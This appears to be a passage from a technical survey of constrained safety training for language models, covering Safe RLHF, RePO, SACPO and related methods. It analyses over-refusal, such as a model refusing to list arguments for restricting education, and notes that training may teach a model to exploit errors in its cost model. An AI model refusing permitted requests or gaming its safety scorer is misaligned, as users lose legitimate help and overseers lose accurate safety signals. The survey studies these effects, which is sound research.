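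In this example, one risky prompt has three possible responses, and β = 1. The reference model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time (reward 3, cost 4), a safe and useful answer 30% of the time (reward 2, cost −2), and a refusal 20% of the time (reward −1, cost −6).

With λ = 0, the formula gives the harmful answer a weight of 0.5 × e³, or 10.04. The safe answer gets 2.22 and the refusal 0.07, so the model gives the harmful answer 81% of the time and its average cost is 2.86. Raising λ shrinks the harmful answer's weight and increases the other two, with the refusal's growing fastest. A budget of 0 requires a λ of about 0.32, and a budget of −3 requires about 0.68. The last row of the table shows the result of forbidding every response with a positive cost, which removes the harmful answer and leaves the other two in the same proportions as at λ = 0.

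| Limit | Harmful | Safe answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 18% | 1% | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Average cost at most 0 | 38% | 56% | 7% | 0 | 2.18 |
| Average cost at most −3 | 5% | 63% | 32% | −3 | 1.08 |
| Every cost at most 0 | 0% | 97% | 3% | −2.13 | 1.90 |

At a budget of 0, more than a third of the responses are harmful, because two safe answers at −2 each cancel one harmful answer at 4. Tightening the budget to −3 removes most of the harm, but refusals rise from 7% to 32%. A model that always gave the safe answer would average −2, which is over this budget, so only refusals can bring the average down far enough.

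Compared with the budget of −3, forbidding positive costs eliminates harm, cuts refusals to a low rate, and gives a much higher reward. Its higher average cost, −2.13, doesn't explain the improvement, because with a budget of −2.13 the best policy would still be harmful 11% of the time and refuse 20% of the time.

Part of this result comes from the KL penalty, which discourages the model from dropping responses that the reference model gives often. Without the penalty, the best policy at a budget of −3 would mix 75% safe answers with 25% refusals and never be harmful. Even without the penalty, the best policy at a budget of 0 would be harmful a third of the time. The numbers are invented, and a real cost model does not always give refusals the lowest cost. But whenever the budget is below the cost of an ordinary good answer, the model has to produce some responses that score as safer than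 that answer, and these may well be refusals.

### Safety compensation

Very low costs on some responses can offset unsafe responses, so that the average cost meets the budget. Peng and colleagues call this problem safety compensation. In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a budget of 0, although the second response is unsafe.

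Letting low-cost responses offset harmful ones can be worse across prompts than within one prompt. Suppose that half of the training prompts are harmless questions about cooking, whose answers always have a cost of −4, and the other half are the risky prompt above. The model can then average a cost of up to 4 on the risky prompt and still meet an overall budget of 0. The policy with no penalty averages only 2.86 there, so adding the harmless prompts makes the constraint inactive. λ falls to zero, and 81% of the responses to the risky prompt are harmful.

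Peng and colleagues looked for the effect in real training runs. They chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above, near and below zero, and ran each method five times on each set. On the set that started below zero, nearly half of Alpaca's responses were unsafe. Training under the expected-cost constraint did not make the model any safer there, because the average cost already satisfied the constraint. Across these runs, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

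The alternative is to constrain every response, which Dai and colleagues considered and then relaxed. Du and colleagues explain that this constraint is hard to meet with a neural network because every possible response must have a cost of at most zero. A language model gives every possible next token a positive probability, so unless sampling excludes unlikely tokens, any harmful text could appear and the model cannot meet the constraint exactly.

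### RePO: penalising only the unsafe responses

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost c with the rectified cost, max(c, 0). A response with a cost of 5 still counts as 5, but one with a cost of −10 counts as 0 and cannot offset anything. In the two-prompt example, the average rises from −2.5 to 2.5. RePO then maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ E[max(c, 0)]

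The average rectified cost is zero only if no response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that the per-response constraint is equivalent to a problem in which λ can grow without limit. The penalty can become infinitely large if any response is unsafe, but is zero for any λ if all responses are safe.

In the worked case, the best policy under the ordinary penalty at λ = 1 is harmful 0.4% of the time and refuses 64% of the time. With the rectified cost at the same λ, the best policy is harmful 7% of the time but refuses only 3% of the time. Raising λ to 2 reduces the harmful share to 0.15%, and refusals stay at 3% because the rectified penalty treats a safe answer and a refusal alike. The harmful share approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

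In RePO, the average rectified cost can never be strictly below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the usual argument that some finite λ solves the problem doesn't apply. After each update, RePO adds the step size times the batch's average rectified cost to λ. This amount is never negative, so λ never decreases. On Alpaca-7B, λ starts at 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a cap of 15. If the average rectified cost stays at 5, λ reaches the cap in 28 updates.

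The policy update splits each batch by the sign of the cost. For responses the cost model scores as safe, it uses only the clipped reward term, which optimizes for helpfulness. For responses the cost model scores as unsafe, it combines the reward and cost terms as Safe RLHF does.

This split only approximates the rectified objective, because the cost term uses advantages from a critic trained on ordinary costs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of an advantage does not show whether a response is safe, which is why they split the batch instead of rectifying the advantages. Even with the split, if the critic predicts a cost of 4 and an unsafe response has a cost of 1, its cost advantage is about −3, so the cost term makes the response more likely. That may help on a prompt where every other response is worse, but it departs from the rectified objective.

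RePO is also more sensitive to errors in individual cost scores, because errors that cancel in an ordinary average do not cancel after rectifying. If every response has a true cost of −1, but the cost model is off by 2 in either direction equally often, the scores are 1 and −3. Their average is still −1, which correctly shows a safe model. But the average rectified cost is 0.5, so λ keeps rising and training keeps penalising half of the safe responses. This is a realistic concern with a cost model that misclassifies about 15% of responses, and it could encourage over-refusal.

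### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, using a budget of 0. They had first trained the Llama model to follow instructions. The cost and reward models scored each trained model's responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated the safety of responses to 100 of those prompts and to four other sets, with 418 prompts on topics such as physical danger and hate speech. A rating above 5 out of 10 counted as safe.

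| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
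| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF results confirm that average cost is a poor guide to how many responses are unsafe. On Llama, the trained model's average cost was almost seven points under budget, yet the same cost model classified nearly a quarter of its responses as unsafe. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO differed by only 1.35 points in average cost, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's.

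Peng and colleagues also tested SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. On Llama it gained the most reward, 2.90 points, but its average cost was 4.12 and only 53.73% of its responses were safe.

The cost model released with Safe RLHF's first round both guided RePO's training and produced these safety figures, so RePO may have learned to give responses that this cost model wrongly scores as safe. GPT-4o's ratings are a partial check, and they also favour RePO by more than 20 points on both models. GPT-4o rated about 70% of RePO's responses safe, compared with over 90% for the cost model, but most of the prompts were different, so the gap does not measure how much the cost model overstates safety.

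It is less clear that rectifying the cost caused the improvement. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that change alone, but other settings also differed. On Alpaca, their Safe RLHF baseline was Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained with their own settings. On Llama, Peng and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, using a language model learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the baseline and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for RePO. For RePO, they also multiplied the reward term by 0.05 and left the cost term unscaled, which increased the weight of cost relative to reward by a factor of 20. They list no such scaling for the baseline.

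The Llama baseline also differed from an ordinary Lagrangian method. Its λ had a floor of 1 and a cap of 80, so training kept penalising cost however safe the model already was. In the worked case, the best policy at λ = 1 has an average cost of −4.5 and refuses most of the time, even though the budget is 0. The floor could explain why the Llama baseline ended far under its budget and lost reward.

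At the best solution of the constrained problem, average cost equals the budget unless λ is zero. Neither baseline's average cost on the test prompts was near its budget of 0, so the harm that the budget permits in exchange for reward does not fully explain their remaining unsafe responses. Incomplete training, overshoot or a different mix of test prompts could have contributed. The runs on prompts where Alpaca already met the budget are better evidence of safety compensation, because the constraint allowed many unsafe responses there from the start.

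### Limits on the share of unsafe responses

If the cost is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, like the rule-violation costs in Girgis and colleagues' tests, the average cost is the unsafe rate, so the budget can limit that rate directly. A budget of 0.05 allows 5% of responses to be unsafe.

In the worked case, a 5% limit on violations leaves 5% harmful answers, 92% safe ones and 3% refusals. The budget of −3 on the ordinary cost also leaves about 5% harmful answers, but it makes the model refuse ten times as often. Counting violations avoids the extra refusals because a refusal no longer counts for more than a safe answer. The limit also keeps its meaning if the scale of the cost model's scores changes, as long as zero still separates safe from unsafe.

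But this count ignores severity. A response with a cost of 0.1 counts as much as one with a cost of 12, so a model could meet the limit by avoiding minor violations while still producing a few very harmful responses. The rectified cost is a compromise between the two approaches. It ignores extra safety but gives worse harm more weight. Harmless prompts also lower the overall violation rate. If 90% of prompts are harmless and never lead to an unsafe response, an overall limit of 5% permits unsafe responses to half of the risky ones. A developer can prevent this by applying the limit to risky prompts alone.

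### High-confidence limits

Training uses only a sample of responses, so a model can meet its budget on the sample and exceed it in general. Chittepu et al. (2025) address this with HC-RLHF, which they describe as replacing the expected-cost constraint with a high-confidence guarantee of safety. It uses the Seldonian framework for machine learning, in which the user states a constraint and how much risk of breaking it is acceptable.

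A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea of what such a guarantee demands. Suppose that a developer tests a finished model on n new prompts, with one response to each, and that costs always lie between −20 and 20. With 95% confidence, the true average cost is at most

measured average + 40 × √( ln(20) / (2n) )

With 1,000 responses, the added margin is 1.55, so the measured average must be −1.55 or lower to show that the true average is at most 0. With 10,000 responses, the margin shrinks to 0.49. For an unsafe rate, 299 responses with no violations are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

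These figures assume that the test prompts are independent draws from the prompts that users will send, and that the developer fixed the model before looking at the test results. The guarantee would be undermined if the developer tried many models on the same prompts and kept the one that passed, or if users searched for prompts that make the model fail. The bound applies only to the cost model's scores, so it does not cover harm that the cost model misses. And if the constraint limits an average cost, high confidence that the model meets it does not rule out safety compensation.

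### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

RAD (2026), another method with Chittepu as first author, constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. Chittepu and colleagues describe its condition as distributional dominance and enforce it using optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible.

First-order stochastic dominance, the simplest form of dominance, requires that at every cost threshold, such as −5, 0 or 5, the share of the trained model's responses above the threshold be no larger than in a comparison distribution. Very safe responses therefore cannot compensate for an increase in very harmful ones.

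This condition can also be too strict. In the worked case, the policy that forbids every positive cost fails the test against the reference model, even though it looks like a clear improvement on a model that is harmful half the time. It fails because it replaces most refusals with safe answers, so 97% of its responses cost more than −5, compared with 80% of the reference model's. The policy with a budget of −3 passes because it is harmful less often than the reference model and refuses more often. When refusals have the lowest costs, requiring dominance over a model that often refuses prevents training from making refusals rarer, even where a safe answer would serve the user better.

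## Harm, helpfulness and over-refusal in the trained models

Dai and colleagues trained three models, Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, one for each round of Safe RLHF. Human labellers judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The result is from 2023, and the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model used was already a generation old when the paper appeared. A model that refused every request would do even better on this measure, so it also matters how often the constrained models refuse harmless requests.

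### The three Beaver rounds

In the first round, Dai and colleagues took most of their prompts from public collections of safety-related questions. They gathered three to six responses to each prompt, giving 3 to 15 pairs to compare. As training went on, the model learned to handle most of the public safety prompts, so the team added its own red-team prompts from the second round onward.

The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that the team had kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Human judges and GPT-4 compared pairs of models on these prompts, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points means judges should prefer the higher-rated model with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).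 The table gives Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B, with that probability in brackets.

| Judges | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | +363.86 (89%) | +237.98 (80%) |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (80%) | +268.31 (82%) |

The unified cost and reward models give a rougher measure of each round. Alpaca's responses were split almost evenly between costs above and below zero. The first round shifted responses towards lower costs, and the second reduced the number with costs above zero. In the third, rewards rose while most responses stayed safe.

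### Limits of the Beaver evaluation

The evaluation prompts came largely from safety categories and attacks, and the paper reports no separate refusal rate on harmless prompts. The results show that Beaver-v3 rarely gives a harmful answer to a risky question, but not whether it still answers a harmless question that sounds risky. The same researchers wrote the attacks used for training and evaluation, so outsiders might have found weaknesses that the researchers missed. Each conversation consisted of a single question and answer.

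Some of the refusals that Dai and colleagues counted as improvements are debatable. One red-team prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 listed some, such as less crowded classrooms, and this was counted as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 replied that it could not explain the advantages because restriction goes against every principle of equitable education. A student preparing for a debate might reasonably call that over-refusal. If annotators label Beaver-v2's answer unsafe, the cost model learns to penalise it, and training then produces the refusal as intended.

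The gain in helpfulness also depends on how judges define it. GPT-4's instructions for judging helpfulness included politeness, depth of explanation and engagement with the user, and a long, courteous refusal can provide all three. Beaver-v3's published refusals fit this description. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, it declines, discusses the law, and recommends mental health professionals and a crisis centre.

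In a later test with human raters, helpfulness fell rather than rose. For *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained Alpaca-7B to imitate responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, then ran Safe RLHF's published code on the resulting model. Five annotators judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions, and were told to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. They rated 93.2% of the constrained model's responses safe, up from 43% for its starting model, but 49.7% helpful, down from 86.8%.

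Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between their human and automatic results to different definitions of helpfulness. The 37-point fall shows that Safe RLHF's helpfulness gain doesn't carry over to a test in which helping means doing what the user asked. It doesn't measure over-refusal, because many of the test questions are requests for something harmful, and the study's instructions count a correct refusal as unhelpful.

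Reward model scores can be even more misleading. On a scale of 0 to 10, the reward model from Safe RLHF's first round gave the rerun 10 for helpfulness and its starting model 0.19. But the rerun had been trained with a nearly identical reward model, and its advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues used the unified models or GPT-4 as judges.

### Safe RLHF-V: images and text

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that take an image along with text. They collected images for 20 kinds of harm, had a model write prompts about them, and gathered pairs of responses to 32,000 prompts. As in Safe RLHF, each pair has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety.

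Training was less stable than with text alone. When the multiplier λ could grow freely, the model sometimes collapsed, so Ji and colleagues capped λ. In their published run, λ quickly reached the cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer. It then oscillated as the cost moved above and below its limit, and finally fell to zero.

GPT-4o compared each of three trained models, all with about seven billion parameters, with its starting model on five safety benchmarks. The table shows the win rates averaged over the five benchmarks, where 50% would mean no change.

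| Starting model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llava-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

All three models improved in both safety and helpfulness. The average gain was 18 points for safety and 22 for helpfulness, or 37% and 44% relative to an even 50%. Neither pair of figures matches the gains of 34.2% and 34.3% in the paper's abstract.

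Optimising for safety alone can make a model much safer than constrained training does. On the team's own benchmark, Llava-1.5-7B won 95.7% of safety comparisons after PPO on safety preferences only, compared with 57.9% after constrained training. These win rates come from comparing pairs of responses, so they do not measure how often the models responded unsafely or refused harmless requests.

### How a limit on cost encourages refusals

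A refusal usually contains nothing that falls into a category of harm, so a cost model will tend to give it a low score. Whether training favours the refusal on a given prompt depends on how much reward it loses and how much cost it saves. Leaving the KL penalty aside, refusing beats answering when

λ > (reward of answer − reward of refusal) / (cost of answer − cost of refusal)

provided that the refusal has the lower cost. Suppose an ordinary harmless question has an answer with reward 2 and cost −2, and a refusal has reward −1 and cost −6. Refusing loses 3 points of reward and saves 4 points of cost, so it wins once λ exceeds 0.75. All prompts share one multiplier, so dangerous prompts can raise λ past this threshold and make the model refuse the harmless question too.

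The model will start to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous at a lower λ than obviously harmless ones. If the word "kill" leads the cost model to score a good answer about a computer program at 1 instead of −2, refusing lowers the cost by 7 points and scores better overall at a λ of only 0.43. Over-refusal benchmarks use this kind of question.

A budget below zero can force a model to refuse harmless prompts even when none of its responses are unsafe. Suppose the costs are the same as before, the budget is −3, and one fifth of the prompts are dangerous. A model that refuses every dangerous prompt and answers the rest has an average cost of 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × (−2) = −2.8, which is over budget. To reach −3, it has to refuse 6.25% of the harmless prompts. If half the prompts were dangerous, the average would be −4 and the model would not need to refuse any harmless ones.

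Adding harmless prompts thus loosens the constraint when their answers have a cost below the budget, as in the earlier cooking example, and tightens it when the cost is above the budget, as with answers at −2 and a budget of −3. Safe RLHF used a budget of −3 in its last two rounds, but the average cost of a good answer to a harmless prompt has not been published, so it is unclear whether harmless prompts tightened the constraint in those rounds.

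Cost models do not always give refusals the lowest costs. Pandit and colleagues give an example of a refusal that Safe RLHF's cost model scored at 0.70, which would count as unsafe. Safe RLHF-V's annotation scheme rates safety from −3 to 3 and gives a bare refusal only 0 or 1, keeping 2 and 3 for responses with stronger advice and warnings. A cost model trained on such ratings should favour a refusal with guidance over a bare one. This improves how a model declines dangerous requests, but a user whose harmless question is refused still doesn't get an answer.

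### What works against over-refusal

The helpfulness reward counteracts over-refusal most directly, since refusing a harmless question normally scores poorly. It works only if training includes harmless prompts, as Safe RLHF's did, and the model sometimes answers them. If a model already refuses a harmless question 99% of the time, both responses that Safe RLHF samples will be refusals in 98% of cases, leaving the reward no answer to reinforce.

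Safe RLHF also trains the model on Alpaca's example answers with a supervised loss. This loss does not depend on what the model samples, so it should help keep the model willing to comply. But Dai and colleagues lowered its coefficient after each round, so this effect probably weakened as the limit on harm became stricter. Alpaca's instructions are also mostly ordinary tasks, so training on them may do little to prevent refusals of questions that only sound dangerous.

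The multiplier λ can also limit over-refusal, because it falls once the model meets its budget. At λ = 0, cost no longer affects training, and the reward favours answering harmless prompts. λ reached zero in the published Safe RLHF-V run, but it falls that far only if the model can stay within the budget without a penalty. In the example with a budget of −3, the model would refuse less as λ fell, its average cost would rise above −3, and λ would rise again. λ would settle at a level where the model still refuses some harmless prompts.

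In the first round, the KL penalty also favoured answering because the reference model, Alpaca, often complied even with harmful requests. In later rounds, if the previous Beaver model had learned to refuse some harmless questions, the penalty would have helped preserve those refusals.

### Refusal rates on harmless prompts

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on XSTest, which has 250 prompts of this kind and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Both kinds matter because a model that answers everything would never over-refuse.

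Kim and colleagues may have published the only XSTest result for a language model trained with PPO-Lagrangian. They compared their rerun of Safe RLHF with several models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. SACPO, P-SACPO and SafeDPO are versions of DPO designed for safety. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, counting both partial and full refusals of the harmless prompts.

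| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF (rerun) | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

The Safe RLHF model refused only 8 of the 250 harmless prompts, so constrained PPO does not always produce a model that refuses whatever sounds alarming. But the model gave unsafe responses to 31 of the 200 unsafe prompts, which suggests that it avoided over-refusal partly because it was not very strict.

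With 250 prompts, a 95% confidence interval around 3.2% runs from about 1.6% to 6.2%. The differences between Safe RLHF, SACPO and DPO on harmlessness are only a few prompts and could easily be due to chance. SafeDPO's 12.4%, with an interval from about 9% to 17%, is clearly higher.

SafeDPO aims to meet the per-response constraint, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this makes the model conservative on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The constraint does not require such caution, since in the earlier case with three possible answers, forbidding every positive cost left refusals at only 3%. More likely, a network trained hard to avoid unsafe answers generalises from surface features such as the word "kill".

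Which model is preferable depends on the mix of requests its users send. Suppose the XSTest rates held for a service that receives 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound harmful. The Safe RLHF model would give about 16 unsafe responses and refuse 16 harmless requests, while SafeDPO would give no unsafe responses and refuse 62 harmless requests. With ten times as many such harmless requests, SafeDPO would refuse 620 of them to avoid the same 16 unsafe responses.

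Kim and colleagues give no XSTest score for the starting model, so it is unclear how many refusals the constraint caused. Apart from a smaller batch size, they used the hyperparameters from Dai and colleagues' paper. That paper lists different settings for each round, so the budget could have been 0 or −3. Training the same model at several budgets and measuring refusals on harmless prompts each time would test the constraint's effect directly.

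No XSTest or OR-Bench score seems to be available for the original Beaver models or for RePO, so it is unclear whether rectifying the cost reduces over-refusal in practice.

### Comparison with other safety-trained models

Over-refusal is common in safety-trained models that never had a cost constraint. In a large audit, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports XSTest over-refusal rates of 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates match 19 and 2 refusals out of all 450 XSTest prompts, but neither gives a whole number out of the 250 safe prompts. If the rates were calculated over all 450, the models refused 7.6% and 0.8% of the safe prompts. The Safe RLHF rerun's 3.2% lies between those figures, but the comparison is loose because the judges differed.

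A model's measured over-refusal can depend on the benchmark. *OR-Bench* (2024) also tests over-refusal, concentrating on ambiguous requests and borderline intent. The audit found that several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), XSTest may also be getting too easy for the best models. A low refusal rate on XSTest alone is therefore limited evidence that a model handles sensitive questions well.

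Refusals are easier to judge than harm. Two automatic judges in the *Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audit agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990, but their correlation for harmful compliance in borderline responses was only 0.356. The refusal rates in Kim and colleagues' table are therefore probably more reliable than the safety rates.

### Limiting refusals directly

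A developer could put a limit on refusals as well as on harm. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, do this with supervised training instead of PPO. They keep the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model, subject to two conditions:

- for every unsafe training prompt, the probability of a refusal must be above a minimum;
- for every safe training prompt, the probability of a refusal must be below a maximum.

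Each prompt has its own multiplier, λ, which rises while the model breaks that prompt's limit. A difficult prompt can receive a heavy penalty without increasing the penalty on an easy one. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, all prompts share the same λ. If v is the amount by which the model breaks a limit, the penalty is λv + αv², with α fixed. The first term is the ordinary Lagrangian penalty, and the second penalizes large violations disproportionately. When λ is 0, a violation of 0.5 receives 25 times the penalty of a violation of 0.1.

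Hounie and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, with 12,000 examples from BeaverTails for safety and 1,000 long Alpaca answers for helpfulness. The trained model refused 100% of unsafe test prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test with ordinary instructions, fell by 5%, compared with 9% for average-constraint methods and other baselines at the same refusal rate.

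The team also measured how far each model had moved from the helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, they measured how often Safe RLHF's unified cost model scored each model's responses as harmless.

| Training | KL divergence on ordinary instructions | Responses scored harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average constraint, first setting | 0.37 | 53% |
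| Average constraint, second setting | 5 | 78% |
| Separate limit for every prompt | 0.2 | 96% |
| Separate limits, relaxed | 0.12 | 77% |
| SafeDPO | 1 | 47% |

The relaxed version lets the model exceed individual limits for a penalty, which keeps it closer to the reference model but makes it less safe. The SafeDPO result is surprisingly poor, since Kim and colleagues reported 97% for their own SafeDPO model with the same cost model and test data. Different starting models and training data could explain part of the gap, but the gap shows how much a baseline's performance can depend on who trains it.

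The AlpacaEval result is encouraging, but it does not measure over-refusal, since few of its instructions sound harmful. The limit applies to the probability of particular listed refusal texts, so a model could satisfy it on a safe prompt by refusing with different wording.

Constrained PPO could avoid that loophole by using a classifier to detect refusals, however the model phrases them. The problem would become

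maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to

E[c | risky prompts] ≤ b and P(refusal | harmless prompts) ≤ f

where f is the highest acceptable refusal rate, such as 2%. Each limit would have its own multiplier. A rise in harmful answers would increase the penalty on cost for risky prompts only, and a rise in unnecessary refusals would increase a separate penalty on harmless prompts. No experiment with this pair of limits in constrained PPO seems to have been published. The high agreement between judges suggests that the refusal rate would be a fairly dependable training signal.

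More detailed safety labels might also help. Ji and colleagues trained two versions of a filter for image-and-text conversations. The version trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels wrongly flagged 47% of safe cases and caught 93% of unsafe ones. The version that also learned three grades of severity wrongly flagged 20% of safe cases and caught 87% of unsafe ones. The filter is separate from the constrained model, so whether severity grades would reduce false alarms in a cost model remains to be tested.

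A limit on refusals still requires someone to decide which prompts are harmless. If a developer classed the question about restricting education as risky, as Dai and colleagues in effect did, the limit would not apply to it, and the trained model could refuse it every time and still get a perfect over-refusal score.

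## Methods that skip the reinforcement-learning loop

Constrained PPO needs six networks, new responses throughout training and careful tuning of λ. Several research groups have therefore kept the limit on harm but dropped PPO, usually training on a fixed set of preference pairs instead. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that PPO is computationally demanding and often unstable, and that adding a constraint makes this worse. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that measurements of a language model's reward and cost are always noisy, so a λ that changes during training partly follows the noise.

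Most of these methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which without a cost term rearranges to r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss removes the reward model altogether:

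−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

Here y_w is the response people preferred and y_l is the other one. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l without generating any text, using only the model being trained and the frozen reference model.

To use DPO with a limit on cost, a developer needs pairs ranked by the combined score r − λc, or some equivalent, and a value for λ. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain λ.

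### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find λ before they train the language model at all. The best policy for each λ has a known formula, so the maximum of the Lagrangian does too. In terms of a cost and a budget, it is

D(λ) = β × E_x[ log E_y[ exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) ] ] + λb

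The inner average is over the reference model's responses to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. D is the dual function, and minimising it gives the λ that solves the constrained problem. In the earlier example with three possible answers and a budget of 0, D is 2.51 at λ = 0, falls to 2.01 at λ = 0.32 and rises to 3.83 at λ = 1. D is convex, so a simple search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

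The method needs a reward model, a cost model, a set of prompts and a required level of safety. It then takes three steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score each one for reward and cost.
2. For each trial λ, weight every response by exp((r − λc)/β). The weighted average cost estimates what the trained model's cost would be. Adjust λ until the estimate meets the limit.
3. Rank pairs of responses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities for r − λc, and run DPO once on the result.

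The first step takes most of the computation needed to find λ, but a developer can reuse the scores for any budget or β. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ was too high when the safety requirement was strict. This is probably because a strict limit shifts weight to responses that the reference model rarely gives. If only one in 1,000 responses to a prompt is safe, 88% of 128-response samples will contain no safe response, and the search will raise λ without reaching the limit.

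Huang and colleagues define the limit as a required improvement over the reference model's average cost. This protects the constraint from a cost model that scores every answer on some topic too high, because the averages for the trained and reference models rise equally. But a model that is four points safer than an unsafe reference model may still be unsafe.

The main test used eight safety requirements, ranging from 1.4 points worse than Alpaca-7B to 5.4 points better, with one model trained for each. The measured improvements closely followed the predictions. This is good evidence that one DPO run can get close to the computed solution, at least for a seven-billion-parameter model. The test doesn't independently show that the models are safer, because Beaver-v1's cost model was used to compute λ, rank the pairs and measure the improvement.

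A second version, PECAN, uses no reward or cost models. It first trains one model with DPO on helpfulness and another on safety, then uses their log-probabilities relative to the reference model as scores. PECAN did slightly worse than the first version, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate log-probabilities.

### Choosing the multiplier by hand

SACPO, the method from Wachi and colleagues, trains for one goal and then for the other. Let π_r be the best model for reward alone. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the best model for r − λc is proportional to

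π_r(y) × exp(−λc(y)/β)

This policy solves a second KL-penalised problem, with π_r as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ as the penalty coefficient. The developer therefore runs DPO on helpfulness preferences with coefficient β, then on harmlessness preferences with coefficient β/λ, starting from the model the first run produces. With β = 0.1, a second coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to λ = 10.

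The two stages can use different prompts and different algorithms. Wachi and colleagues also tried KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. It worked well for helpfulness but did much worse than DPO for safety. The order of the stages does not matter in theory, and the two orders usually gave similar models in practice. The models differed most noticeably when safety came first and the helpfulness stage used a penalty coefficient of 0.01, which is low enough to allow a strong push towards helpfulness.

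SACPO needs no reward or cost model, but the developer has to know the right λ. The algorithm contains no budget, so developers usually train several models with different values of λ and measure them. The result can still be well over budget, as the SACPO model was in Peng and colleagues' Llama test. Wachi and colleagues' bounds on lost reward and excess harm do not help much in choosing λ, because they grow exponentially with the error in λ. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in λ multiplies the main term by about 22,000.

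A variant called P-SACPO reduces the number of training runs by training one helpful model and one deliberately over-cautious model, then averaging their weights in proportions such as 25:75 or 50:50. Making each mixture takes almost no computation, but the result is not guaranteed to match the best model for any λ.

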